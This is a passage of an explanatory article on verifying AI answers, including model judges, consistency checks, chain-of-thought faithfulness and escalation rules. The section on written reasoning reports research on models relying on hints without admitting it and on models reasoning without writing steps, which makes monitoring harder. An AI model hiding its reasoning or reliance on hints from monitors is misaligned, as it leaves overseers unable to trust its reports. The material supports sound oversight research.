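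a = (m − f) / (s − f).

For Model A this is (0.755 − 0.3)/(0.95 − 0.3) = 0.7, and for Model B it is (0.81 − 0.6)/(0.95 − 0.6) = 0.6. The correction works only with error rates measured separately for each model. Using Model A's f for Model B would give Model B an accuracy of 78%, so the worse model would still rank higher.

Experts can supply the missing information by grading a random sample of each model's answers. Sampling separately from the answers the judge passed and those it failed is efficient. For Model B, experts would find that about 70% of the passed answers are right (570 of 810), as are about 16% of the failed ones (30 of 190). Model B's estimated accuracy is then 0.81 × 70.4% + 0.19 × 15.8% = 60%. The same procedure gives 70% for Model A.

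The sample has to be fairly large. If experts grade 150 passes and 50 failures for each model, the estimated ten-point gap has a margin of error of about eight points. Every new model also needs a new sample, because it may be more persuasive. The correction assumes that the experts are right. They can be right about bugs that someone introduced on purpose, but for the café's March their grades would only be more opinions.

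### How accurate are model judges?

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four model judges under favourable conditions, giving them a reference solution and a marking scheme for each mathematics exam problem. The study used 224 answers by secondary-school students and 224 answers to the same problems that models wrote in the style of students. Human experts marked both sets.

| Judge | Same mark as the expert, student work | Same mark, model-written work | Two or more marks off, student work | Two or more marks off, model-written work |
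|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second human marker agreed with the first on 82% of a sample of 50 student answers and was never two marks off, so the marking scheme was clear enough for people to apply consistently.

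Mao and colleagues examined the 64 student answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was at least two marks off. In 26 of them, the disagreement was over how serious an error was, and Gemini often gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic, such as a missing condition. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual layout. Leniency towards work that looks roughly right lets wrong answers pass in the example of Models A and B.

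All four judges did worse on student work, so a judge's error rate depends on who wrote the answer. Part of the gap may come from the students' handwriting, which software had to convert to text. These judges are also older than the best current models. But they used a marking scheme to grade problems with definite solutions, and a judge of the café explanation would have neither.

### Why agreement between judges isn't accuracy

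To test judges on causal explanations, Porbeck and colleagues asked twelve people, mostly graduate students in computer science, to grade 24 explanations of software bugs as pass or fail on four criteria. Three model judges graded the same explanations.

| Criterion | Average agreement between judges and people | Share of explanations that people passed |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 86% | 91% |
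| Gives a clear causal chain | 74% | 78% |
| Tells a developer what to do | 88% | 90% |
| Is brief | 58% | 58% |

Porbeck and colleagues conclude that model judges can reliably replace people on every criterion except brevity, but their study provides almost no evidence that the judges could recognise a bad explanation. A judge that passed every explanation would agree with people as often as people gave a pass, which is the figure in the last column. The real judges' average agreement was no higher than that on any criterion. When judging whether explanations told a developer what to do, Grok-4.1-fast did pass every one, and it agreed with people 90% of the time. A fair test would need more bad explanations, or a measure such as kappa, which would be zero for a judge that passes everything.

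The model judges' verdicts also seemed much more certain than the people's. All twelve people agreed on whether the causal chain was clear for only 17% of the explanations. When Porbeck and colleagues ran each model judge twelve times, its verdicts were unanimous for 74% of the explanations on average. These figures measure different things, because repeated runs of one model mostly give the same opinion, whereas the twelve people each gave their own.

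The study has better evidence that explanations with higher grades are more useful. Porbeck and colleagues gave the explanations to a model that had to repair the bug, then checked the repair by running the test that had failed. In the setting with the largest gap, DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded 89% of the time with explanations in the top quarter by overall score and 34% of the time with those in the bottom quarter. Without an explanation, it succeeded 50% of the time. Some bugs may be easier both to explain and to fix, which would exaggerate the effect. Still, checking repairs this way doesn't depend on another opinion.

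Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for shared mistakes. Suppose two judges grade 100 answers from Model B, and both pass the same 57 of the 60 right answers and the same 24 of the 40 wrong ones. They agree on every verdict, so their kappa is 1, but 27 of the verdicts are wrong. Judges trained on similar text are likely to pass the same wrong answers. Agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is weaker evidence that a verdict is right than agreement between either model and a careful person, though people can share mistakes too.

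### Scores that change with the format

The same judge can also give inconsistent verdicts when the answer format changes. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, compared two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" to a yes-or-no question about whether they were similar.

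These answers don't strictly contradict each other, since 3 is the middle of the scale and a strict reader might call anything below 4 dissimilar. But a developer who counts "yes" answers would get a different result from one who averages ratings, even with the same judge and texts.

To find the cause, Feldhus and colleagues traced which internal parts of five open models affected their verdicts. The models used a set of components in the middle and later layers for both formats. Switching these off ruined the verdicts, but in four of the five models it did no more damage to factual knowledge than switching off an equally large random set. Other components, nearer the output, turn the assessment into a number or a word, and the researchers trace the inconsistency to these. A judge's internal assessment may therefore be steadier than its stated scores. Anyone who can see only the scores should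 use one format throughout and avoid comparing judges tested in different formats.

### Rating arguments when nobody agrees on the answer

In the cases so far, grading went wrong because the judge didn't know or couldn't recognise the right answer. For some questions, such as whether people have free will, experts don't agree on an answer or even on a method for finding one. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls such questions conceptual if people can still make progress on them by weighing arguments, and proposes grading the arguments instead of the conclusions.

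One of their examples is a supposed proof that facts alone can establish a moral duty. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Therefore, Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Experts rated several critiques of this argument from 0 to 1:

- One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, because the premise only reports what someone believes.
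- Another objects to the second premise. To say that all her beliefs are true, including those about duty, is to make a moral claim. The same experts gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

The experts could agree on these ratings without settling whether facts can ever establish a duty. Claude Opus 4 gave the worthless critique 0.9.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that such mistakes were common in a small open model, Qwen 3.6-27B. Among critiques that an expert had rated at 0.1 or less, the model gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the 58 written by models and 10% of the 42 written by people. It overrated model-written critiques more often, whereas judges in RealMath-Eval were less accurate on human work. This may be partly because the dataset's makers deliberately included model-written critiques that other judges had overrated. After training on a few hundred expert ratings, the model gave none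 of the 100 bad critiques such a high score. Its overall improvement persisted when the critiques were reworded, so it hadn't just learned to mark down a particular style.

Rating arguments reduces disagreement but doesn't remove it. Cooper and colleagues had four to six people rate 52 critiques independently and then discuss their ratings for seven to eight hours. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement, the raters' average distance from the final group average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 after it. GPT-5, the best model at the time, had a distance of 0.169. In one case, raters agreed on how strong a critique was even though they held opposite views about its conclusion.

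The three large disagreements that remained were about what a text meant, how convincing an imagined case was, and whether the original argument had already allowed for the objection. The figures after discussion slightly overstate each rater's agreement with the group, because the group average includes that rater's own ratings.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

These ratings became the main part of a wider test. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks into a score from 0 (random guessing) to 100. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, developed the index with Anthropic.

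| Benchmark | Weight | What the model does | Estimated ceiling | Best result in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Rates arguments | About 85 | Well below the ceiling |
| ACCoRD | 20% | States probabilities and preferences, which a program checks for consistency | 100 | Well below the ceiling |
| DTBench | 20% | Answers multiple-choice questions about decisions | 100 or very close | 98% of questions right |

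LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) now has 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. A score of 100 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The ceiling is about 85 because the experts' ratings contain noise. If each rating is the argument's true merit plus an independent random error, even a model that predicted the true merit exactly would have a correlation of only √v with the ratings, where v is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from merit. A correlation of 0.85 corresponds to v = 0.72, so about 28% of the variance would be noise.

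A model that reasoned better than the experts would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. A model could also score above 85 without reasoning better, by learning the habits of Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the arguments. LMCA scores are therefore informative while models are clearly worse than the experts, but they will become hard to interpret as models approach the experts' level.

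DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) uses closed questions about a subject on which philosophers disagree. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box that holds $1,000. A very good predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected you to take that box alone, and nothing otherwise. Philosophers have argued for decades about which choice is right, but a question about what a particular theory recommends can have a definite answer. Evidential decision theory favours the action that would be the best news about the outcome. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the theory recommends one box.

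The benchmark has 407 questions with a correct answer, which a second expert checked independently. Another 130 questions ask for the model's own attitude, for example whether it would take one box in Newcomb's problem. According to Epoch AI, these don't count towards the score. Random guessing scores 40%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 98%.

On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, 73.6 ± 2.1. The index's ceiling is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Since models were close to the maximum on DTBench, most of the remaining 17 points must come from rating arguments and staying consistent. The best overall scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected LMCA to start reaching its limit around August 2027. Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2, have come out since, so the current best score is probably higher.

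Models do best on the part with closed questions and an answer key, even though its subject overlaps with LMCA's. This fits the general pattern that checkable tasks are easier for models, but the gap may also arise because knowing what a theory recommends is easier than judging an original argument about it. The index tests only whether models can judge arguments, not whether they can write good ones. Cooper and colleagues want to add a writing test, in which a second model grades each new argument after seeing expert ratings of other arguments against the same text. They report that seeing these ratings makes the second model's grades fairly accurate.

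### What consistency can prove

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) puts related questions to separate copies of the same model and checks whether the replies are consistent, so experts don't need to rate the answers. For example, "A and B" can't be more probable than A alone. Models wrote nearly 14,000 such tests, of 18 types, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers checked by hand.

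The same test works for the café. Suppose one copy of a model gives a 30% probability that the roadworks caused the loss, and another gives a 40% probability that the roadworks caused it and also that the rival café took no customers. The owner can tell that at least one of these numbers is wrong without any evidence about March. If the model used its probabilities as betting prices, it would sell for 30 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the roadworks were the cause, and buy for 40 cents a ticket that pays $1 if both claims are true. It would lose at least 10 cents whatever had happened.

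Inconsistency of this kind is common. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) found that language models simulating people gave incompatible probabilities to a statement and its opposite, including real fact-checking claims. In a controlled test, the discrepancy was larger than the effect of rewording a statement. If a model gives 70% to a claim and 50% to its opposite, the total is 120%, so at least one figure is off by ten points or more.

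Larger models aren't always more consistent. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that models often failed tests of negation. In all three model families it covers, larger models often did worse on some other tests, such as whether they rate a conclusion as at least as probable as the premise that implies it. The rise in scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index therefore doesn't imply progress on every kind of consistency.

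Consistency checks can reveal errors, but passing them doesn't make an answer true. A model that answers "50%" to everything will give a claim and its opposite a total of 100%, and will never rate "A and B" above A. A wider set of questions would expose it, because three causes that exclude one another can't each have a probability of 50%. But no set of such questions would expose a model whose answers about the café are all false but consistent with one another. The model in the betting example could make its answers consistent by lowering the 40% to 20%, but this would give it no new information about March. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* therefore recommends reporting consistency and factual accuracy separately.

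## Does the model's written reasoning make its answer easier to check?

The café owner can't repeat March to test the model's conclusion about the roadworks, so the obvious next step is to ask the model how it reached that conclusion. Whether the reply helps depends on how the owner uses it.

Written reasoning can work as an argument that a reader can check step by step. For example, a model might write that half the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 13, 14 and 15 is 21, so the area is √(21 × 8 × 7 × 6) = 84. If both steps are correct, the area is 84, even if the model guessed the number and made up the steps afterwards.

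People also read reasoning as a record of how the model got its answer, especially when they can't check the steps. If the model writes "I compared the possible causes and the roadworks fit best", the owner has to trust that the model made that comparison and based its conclusion on it.

### Altering one step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it has written:

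1. They collected questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps.
2. They altered one step, for example by changing a number or asserting a wrong answer, and deleted everything after it.
3. They made the model continue from the altered text.
4. They compared the new answer with the old one.

Suppose they changed "half the perimeter is 21" to "half the perimeter is 24". The model could respond in three ways.

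| Response | What the model writes next | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the change | √(21 × 8 × 7 × 6) | 84 |
| Corrects it | "Wait, the sides add up to 42, so half is 21" | 84 |
| Carries it through | √(24 × 11 × 10 × 9) | about 154 |

These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google:

| Test | Normal accuracy | Ignored | Corrected | Carried through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
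| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BBH (hard reasoning puzzles) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder the test was for the model, the more often it carried the wrong step through. The kind of change could explain part of this, since Jia and Mu altered numbers in GSM8K and inserted wrong statements in the other two tests. But when they inserted wrong statements in GSM8K too, the model carried through only 6.5% of them. When they altered numbers in a set of hard arithmetic problems from BBH, it carried through 64.5%. Their conclusion that difficulty matters far more than the kind of change is too strong for those hard arithmetic problems, where the model carried through only 18.6% of the wrong statements, far less than for altered numbers.

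Only the last column of the table is dependable. A model judge sorted the other cases into "ignored" and "corrected", and the share it called "ignored" ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how Jia and Mu worded its instructions. The BBH figure is also too high, because the scoring counted some right answers as wrong. In a random sample, two human annotators found that the model had carried the change through in 24% of the BBH cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. They found 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K, so the order of the benchmarks stays the same.

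Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order. A small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning carried through far fewer changes, at most 17% on any test, and its rates followed difficulty less closely. Jia and Mu tested no large models, so the rates for current ones could be quite different.

On easy tasks, the written reasoning seems to be poor evidence of how the model reached its answer, because the model gives the same answer whatever the text contains. Some researchers argue that the text therefore carries no signal, but a correct derivation still supports the answer, and a careful solver should ignore a wrong step. On hard tasks, the text has more influence on the answer, so it is better evidence of where the answer came from, but a wrong step is also more likely to make the answer wrong.

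### Would the test work on an open-ended explanation?

Jia and Mu's study used only questions with known answers, but a user can check whether a conclusion depends on a step without knowing the right answer. Suppose the model has written "The pavement closed on 1 March, the day sales began to fall." The owner could change the closing date to 20 March, delete everything after that sentence and let the model continue. If it still attributes the whole fall to the roadworks without flagging the date, its conclusion didn't depend on that date.

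The difficulty is in deciding whether the conclusion has changed, which again depends on how the owner groups explanations.

There is also reason to expect written reasoning to be a poorer record of how the model reached its answer on such questions. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, studied how well a monitor can tell that a model relied on a hint, such as a leaked answer, without admitting it. The monitor's success depended more on the task than on whether the model wrote out its reasoning. It depended, for example, on whether the right answer limits the reasoning that can support it. An area of 84 limits the reasoning a good deal, because the steps have to get from the triangle's three sides to 84, whereas many different explanations can lead to the conclusion that the roadworks were the cause.

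### Right answers with flawed reasoning

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for 15% of 80. The model writes that 80 × 0.2 = 12 and answers 12. The answer is right, but the calculation is wrong, because 15% is 0.15 and 80 × 0.2 is 16. The model may well have produced 12 some other way and written a bad justification for it.

Advani measured how common this is in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three model judges scored every step as 1 (correct), 0.5 (partly flawed) or 0 (wrong), and Advani called the reasoning flawed if the average was below 0.8. These are the shares of correct answers with flawed reasoning:

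| Test | Average of three models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 51.4% | 45.8% | 61.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.4% | 44.3% | 62.7% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several documents) | 67.9% | 59.4% | 83.8% |

The cut-off makes these rates rather arbitrary. Reasoning with one wrong step in four averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, while reasoning with one wrong step in ten averages 0.9 and counts as sound, even if everything else depends on that step. The judges also agreed with one another only moderately well (kappa 0.66).

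The models are far smaller than the best current ones, so the rates don't carry over to those. But in the geometry test that scored every sub-goal, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, also got an earlier value wrong in almost half of the problems it answered correctly.

Jia and Mu's results suggest how a model can reach a right answer despite a wrong step, since their small model ignored nearly all the altered steps in school mathematics. Finding an error in the reasoning therefore removes a reason to believe the answer, but doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

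Asking the models to criticise their own reasoning usually lowered the reasoning's score. Advani suggests that models of this size produce text that looks like reflection but adds new mistakes. Giving them documents with the relevant facts helped on mathematics and HotpotQA, but Advani already knew those documents were correct.

### A misleading detail in an economics exam

Reasoning can also be internally consistent but wrong from the start. Suppose a stall can sell q cakes a day at a price of 10 − q pounds, and each cake costs £2 to make. The daily profit is (10 − q)q − 2q = 8q − q², which is highest at q = 4, so the best price is £6. Now suppose the problem also mentions that cakes cost £4 to make at a stall in another town. A model that uses the £4 by mistake will correctly calculate that 6q − q² is highest at q = 3, and it will recommend £7.

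Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 models with irrelevant passages of this kind. The exam had 60 graduate-level problems in microeconomics, each with a verified answer and a worked solution. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation as well as an answer, a model judge also graded the reasoning:

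| Share of responses | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning matches the worked solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning shown | 85.9% | 84.6% |

The passage damaged the reasoning but hardly affected its coherence, so someone who checked only whether the conclusion followed from the steps would have noticed almost no difference. Repeating the question wouldn't have helped much either, because the answers were about as stable over five runs with the passage as without it.

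Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points overall, but it didn't reduce the drop in accuracy. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models without a reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The evidence that the passage made the models more confident is much weaker. In a separate test, Akimitsu asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. They rated the problems 0.18 points easier with the passage, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Difficulty ratings also don't measure confidence in an answer.

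### Which errors do readers miss?

The economics judge had a worked solution to compare with, but most readers of a model's reasoning have only the question and the text. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether such readers notice errors. They showed each of 800 people a moral judgement about a scene, with a model's reasoning for it, and asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They had planted an error in most cases. They also gave the task to six models.

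| Planted error | People who reported an error | Range for the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50–88% |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% | 30–68% |

Readers also reported an error in 15.5% of the unaltered texts, so some of the 39.4% were probably lucky guesses. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to state. But readers who missed an error of any kind agreed with the judgement almost as much as those who read unaltered reasoning. Readers reported fewer errors when the wording was confident (40.5%) than when it was neutral (47.0%).

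Repeating the check didn't stop models from missing omissions. When Park and colleagues had a model check each text five times, it caught every contradiction in all five runs but found only 42% of the omissions in at least one run.

A model found more omissions when the prompt was more specific. With a general prompt, it found 31% of them. With a list of error types to look for, it found 79%, and its false alarm rate stayed at 20%. When asked specifically about omissions, it found 90% but also wrongly flagged half of the sound texts. The model was therefore about four times as likely to flag a text with an omission as a sound one when given the list, but less than twice as likely with the narrower prompt.

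### When the missing step is a rival cause

Omissions matter most in causal explanations. Suppose the model writes: "The pavement closed on 1 March. Sales fell from 1 March. Fewer people walked past, so the roadworks caused the fall." The facts it gives are all true, but it leaves out that the coffee machine also broke on 1 March.

A reader can usually find a missing step in a geometry proof, because some line doesn't follow from the lines above it. The café explanation is also incomplete, because it doesn't rule out other causes, but nothing in the text shows where they are missing, and no rule lists the causes an explanation has to discuss. A reader also can't tell whether the model evaluated and rejected a missing cause or never evaluated it.

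Leaving out a rival explanation makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If roadworks like these and a broken coffee machine would each cut sales by a third 80% of the time, the fall in sales doesn't favour either cause over the other. But if the coffee machine is left out, the fall seems to support the roadworks as the cause.

Park and colleagues' results with different prompts suggest that asking a model "What else changed around 1 March?" works better than asking "Is there a mistake in this?" But a model can only name causes that appear in the information it has or are common enough to guess. It may suggest that a machine broke, but only the owner can know whether one did.

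### Harder problems and stronger writers

The owner could ask a second model to check the explanation. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how well this works on questions with known answers. They had 15 models, most of them open, solve problems and check one another's solutions without seeing the right answers.

On harder problems, the checking models rejected more of the correct solutions. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare, so they rejected a correct solution when their own attempt was wrong. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong solutions they caught.

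Whether a checking model caught a wrong solution depended on which model had written it. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The weaker models contradicted themselves and made other surface errors, while the stronger ones were more likely to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Shared blind spots between the two Qwen models may also have contributed, but nearly all the checking models had more trouble catching the stronger models' errors.

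Suppose half of each model's solutions are right and the checker accepts 95% of the right ones. The checker accepts 32% of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong solutions, so an accepted solution from that model would be right 75% of the time. An accepted solution from Qwen3-32B would be right only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected without checking.

A stronger checker doesn't always help. On hard mathematics problems, the checkers' accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much better at mathematics. But the models being checked have improved too, and for the café question a checker can't work out the right answer for comparison.

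### Solving hard problems without writing

Models may also be becoming less dependent on written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests new models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow people to oversee AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

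One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was an estimated 6 minutes.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought if their initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some design changes have the same effect. Since developers pursue better prediction anyway, Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

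Training may be able to change this trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages a model to put as much information as possible about its upcoming output into its chain of thought. After this training, monitors that read the model's chain of thought predicted its safety-related behaviour better on three benchmarks.

If a model can solve a problem without writing anything, the steps it shows may have played no part in finding the answer. This makes them less useful as a record of how the model found it, but they support the answer just as well. A Lean proof, for example, is just as easy to check if the model found it without any visible working.

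### What a good-looking chain of thought is worth

A feature of the reasoning is evidence that the answer is right only if the feature appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. In Akimitsu's exam, coherence barely met this condition. With the misleading passage, about 85% of the answers followed from the reasoning shown, but only 49% were right. Even if every right answer came with coherent reasoning, knowing that the reasoning was coherent would raise the chance of a right answer only from 49% to about 60%.

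A reader can infer much more when the steps can be checked one at a time and together leave no gap. Checking them establishes the answer for the triangle but not for the café. The café's owner can still compare the explanation's claim that the pavement closed on 1 March with the council's records, whereas the bare answer "roadworks" gives no date to check. Even if the date is right, the explanation leaves out the broken coffee machine.

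## Which tasks should go to a stronger check or to a person?

The café owner has one explanation to check and can spend a morning comparing its dates with the council's records. A company that receives a thousand explanations a day has to choose which ones to check that carefully. One proposal is to choose by task family, a group of tasks that share the same structure and can be checked in the same way.

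| Task family | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical geometry | What is the area of this triangle? | Accept the answer once a program has checked it |
| Proofs in prose | Why do a triangle's angles add up to 180°? | Ask a stronger model to rewrite the proof for Lean |
| Rules behind examples | On which days are sales low? | Get a second answer from a different model, then look for a case on which the two rules disagree |
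| Causal explanations | Why did sales fall in March? | Give the answer to a person who can look for more evidence |
| Questions that no available evidence can settle | Would this customer have come in without the roadworks? | Decline to give a single answer, and say what is missing |

A system can use routing, escalation, or both. Routing means choosing in advance, from the kind of task, how answers will be checked. Escalation means passing on a single answer because something about it looks doubtful, such as low confidence or a disagreement with another model. Because routing relies on how often models get similar tasks wrong, it can catch a wrong answer that looks fine, but it treats all tasks of the same kind alike. Escalation can pick out doubtful answers among them, but it misses wrong answers that show no sign of being wrong.

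### When a review pays for itself

Suppose a missed error costs the company 1,000 and a review costs 20. The average saving from a review is the error rate, times the share of errors the reviewer catches, times 1,000.

| Task | Error rate before review | Share caught | Saving per review | Worth 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal reports | 15% | 60% | 90 | Yes |
| Geometry answers, after an automatic check | 0.1% | 60% | 0.60 | No |
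| Causal reports, weaker reviewer | 15% | 10% | 15 | No |

The geometry answers don't need a person because so few errors are left to find. The causal reports should go to a person, but only one who is good at finding the errors. A reviewer who can look at the till records and phone the staff might catch 60% of them. One who only reads the report might catch 10%, because nothing looks wrong in a report that leaves out the broken coffee machine. Whether to use a stronger model also depends on how many errors are left and what share of them it would catch.

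Reviewers also reject some correct reports. If the weaker reviewer rejects one correct report in ten and each wrong rejection costs 100 in extra work, the saving falls from 15 to 6.50.

The calculation needs an error rate, which is hard to estimate for causal explanations. The company could estimate it from past cases in which the cause was later found, but those cases may have been easier than the rest.

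### Chow's rule

In papers on character recognition published in 1957 and 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should decline to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for handing the case over. If the machine has probability p of being right, its average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the machine should answer only if p is greater than 1 − c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example where c = 0.2, which makes the threshold 0.8. The decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, so a system only needs to determine whether p is above or below the threshold.

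For the company, c is 20/1,000, or 0.02, so the threshold is 98%. That threshold is right only if handing a case over costs nothing beyond the fee, but the better reviewer still misses 40% of errors. A review by that person therefore saves 600 × (1 − p), which exceeds the fee of 20 only if p is below 96.7%. For the weaker reviewer, the threshold is 80%.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states a version of the rule in which the cost of handing over can vary from case to case, so each task family can have its own threshold.

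Lowering the error rate means handing over more cases. Suppose 1,000 causal reports fall into four groups, and the model's stated confidence is accurate:

| Confidence | Reports | Wrong | Saving per review (60% caught) | Error rate in the rows below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 300 | 6.3% |
| 80% | 120 | 24 | 120 | 3.8% |
| 95% | 480 | 24 | 30 | 1.0% |
| 99% | 200 | 2 | 6 | – |

Without review, 15% of the reports are wrong. Sending the 200 most doubtful reports for review lowers the error rate among the remaining 800 to 6.3%. To lower the rate from 3.8% to 1.0%, the company has to send another 480. Chow pointed out these diminishing returns in 1970, and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) also describes them. Here review is worthwhile for every group except the one at 99%.

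The weaker reviewer saves a sixth as much, or 50 per report in the top row and exactly 20 in the second. Sending that person every causal report would lose money, but escalating only the most doubtful fifth would still save money overall.

### Confident errors

The rule works only if the confidence figures are accurate. Suppose the model is right about only 85% of the 200 reports to which it gives 99% confidence. Thirty of them are then wrong, and none of those 30 goes to a reviewer, although reviewing them would save 90 each. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule requires knowing the probabilities exactly, which is impossible in practice.

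*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs badly when the probabilities are very inaccurate. They proposed separate thresholds for different classes of data. Separate thresholds would help if the model is overconfident about causes but not about geometry, because the company could require a higher stated confidence for causal reports.

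Separate thresholds don't help if right and wrong reports in the same family have the same confidence. Coherent reasoning and agreement between runs don't reliably distinguish them either. The company can still send a random sample of its most confident reports for review. This won't catch most of the errors, but it will show how common they are and whether the whole family needs a different route.

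### Passing questions to a stronger model

A model cascade uses the same idea to reduce cost. A cheap model answers first, and the software passes the question to a more expensive one if a confidence score is too low. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) cites a cascade that reduced use of the strongest model by up to 82.5%.

Passing a question on helps only if the cheap model is wrong and the expensive one is right. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions:

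| | Expensive model right | Expensive model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model right | 60 | 5 |
| Cheap model wrong | 15 | 20 |

The cheap model gets 65 questions right and the expensive one 75. An ideal cascade would pass on only the 15 questions in the lower left cell and get 80 right, more than either model alone. A cascade using a score that perfectly identified the cheap model's errors would also get 80 right, but it would pass on 35 questions and waste money on the 20 that the expensive model also gets wrong.

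In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) tested cascades built from eight models on five sets of questions about mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model available for the same budget. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and at most 0.43 points in the rest.

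To find out why, Bouchard simulated confidence scores that ranked a right answer above a wrong one 90% of the time. When the scores reflected only whether the current model was right, adding a third model improved accuracy on four of the five sets. The gain disappeared when the scores also reflected how hard the question was for every model. A low score then often means that the later models will fail too, as in the lower right cell of the table.

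A system can instead learn to defer, using past cases to predict when the next model or person will do better. Two of Bouchard's nine scores worked this way, predicting the difference between the current and next models' results. On four of the five sets, one of these scores, which used a numerical summary of the question and answer, gave cascades a gain 1.3 to 2.7 points larger than a score that used the same summary to predict only whether the current model was right. The two were about equal on the fifth set. But some simple scores based on token probabilities did just as well, and one of them gave the largest gain of all.

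Most cascades wait for a complete answer before deciding whether to hand the question over. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes estimating the model's chance of success while it is still writing, so that the software can stop an attempt that is likely to fail and hand the question over sooner.

All of Bouchard's questions had known answers or tests, so Bouchard could choose thresholds by measuring accuracy. Nobody can tune a cascade this way on questions like the one about the café's March. A company could instead tune it on server failures with known causes and hope the thresholds carry over.

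### A second independent answer

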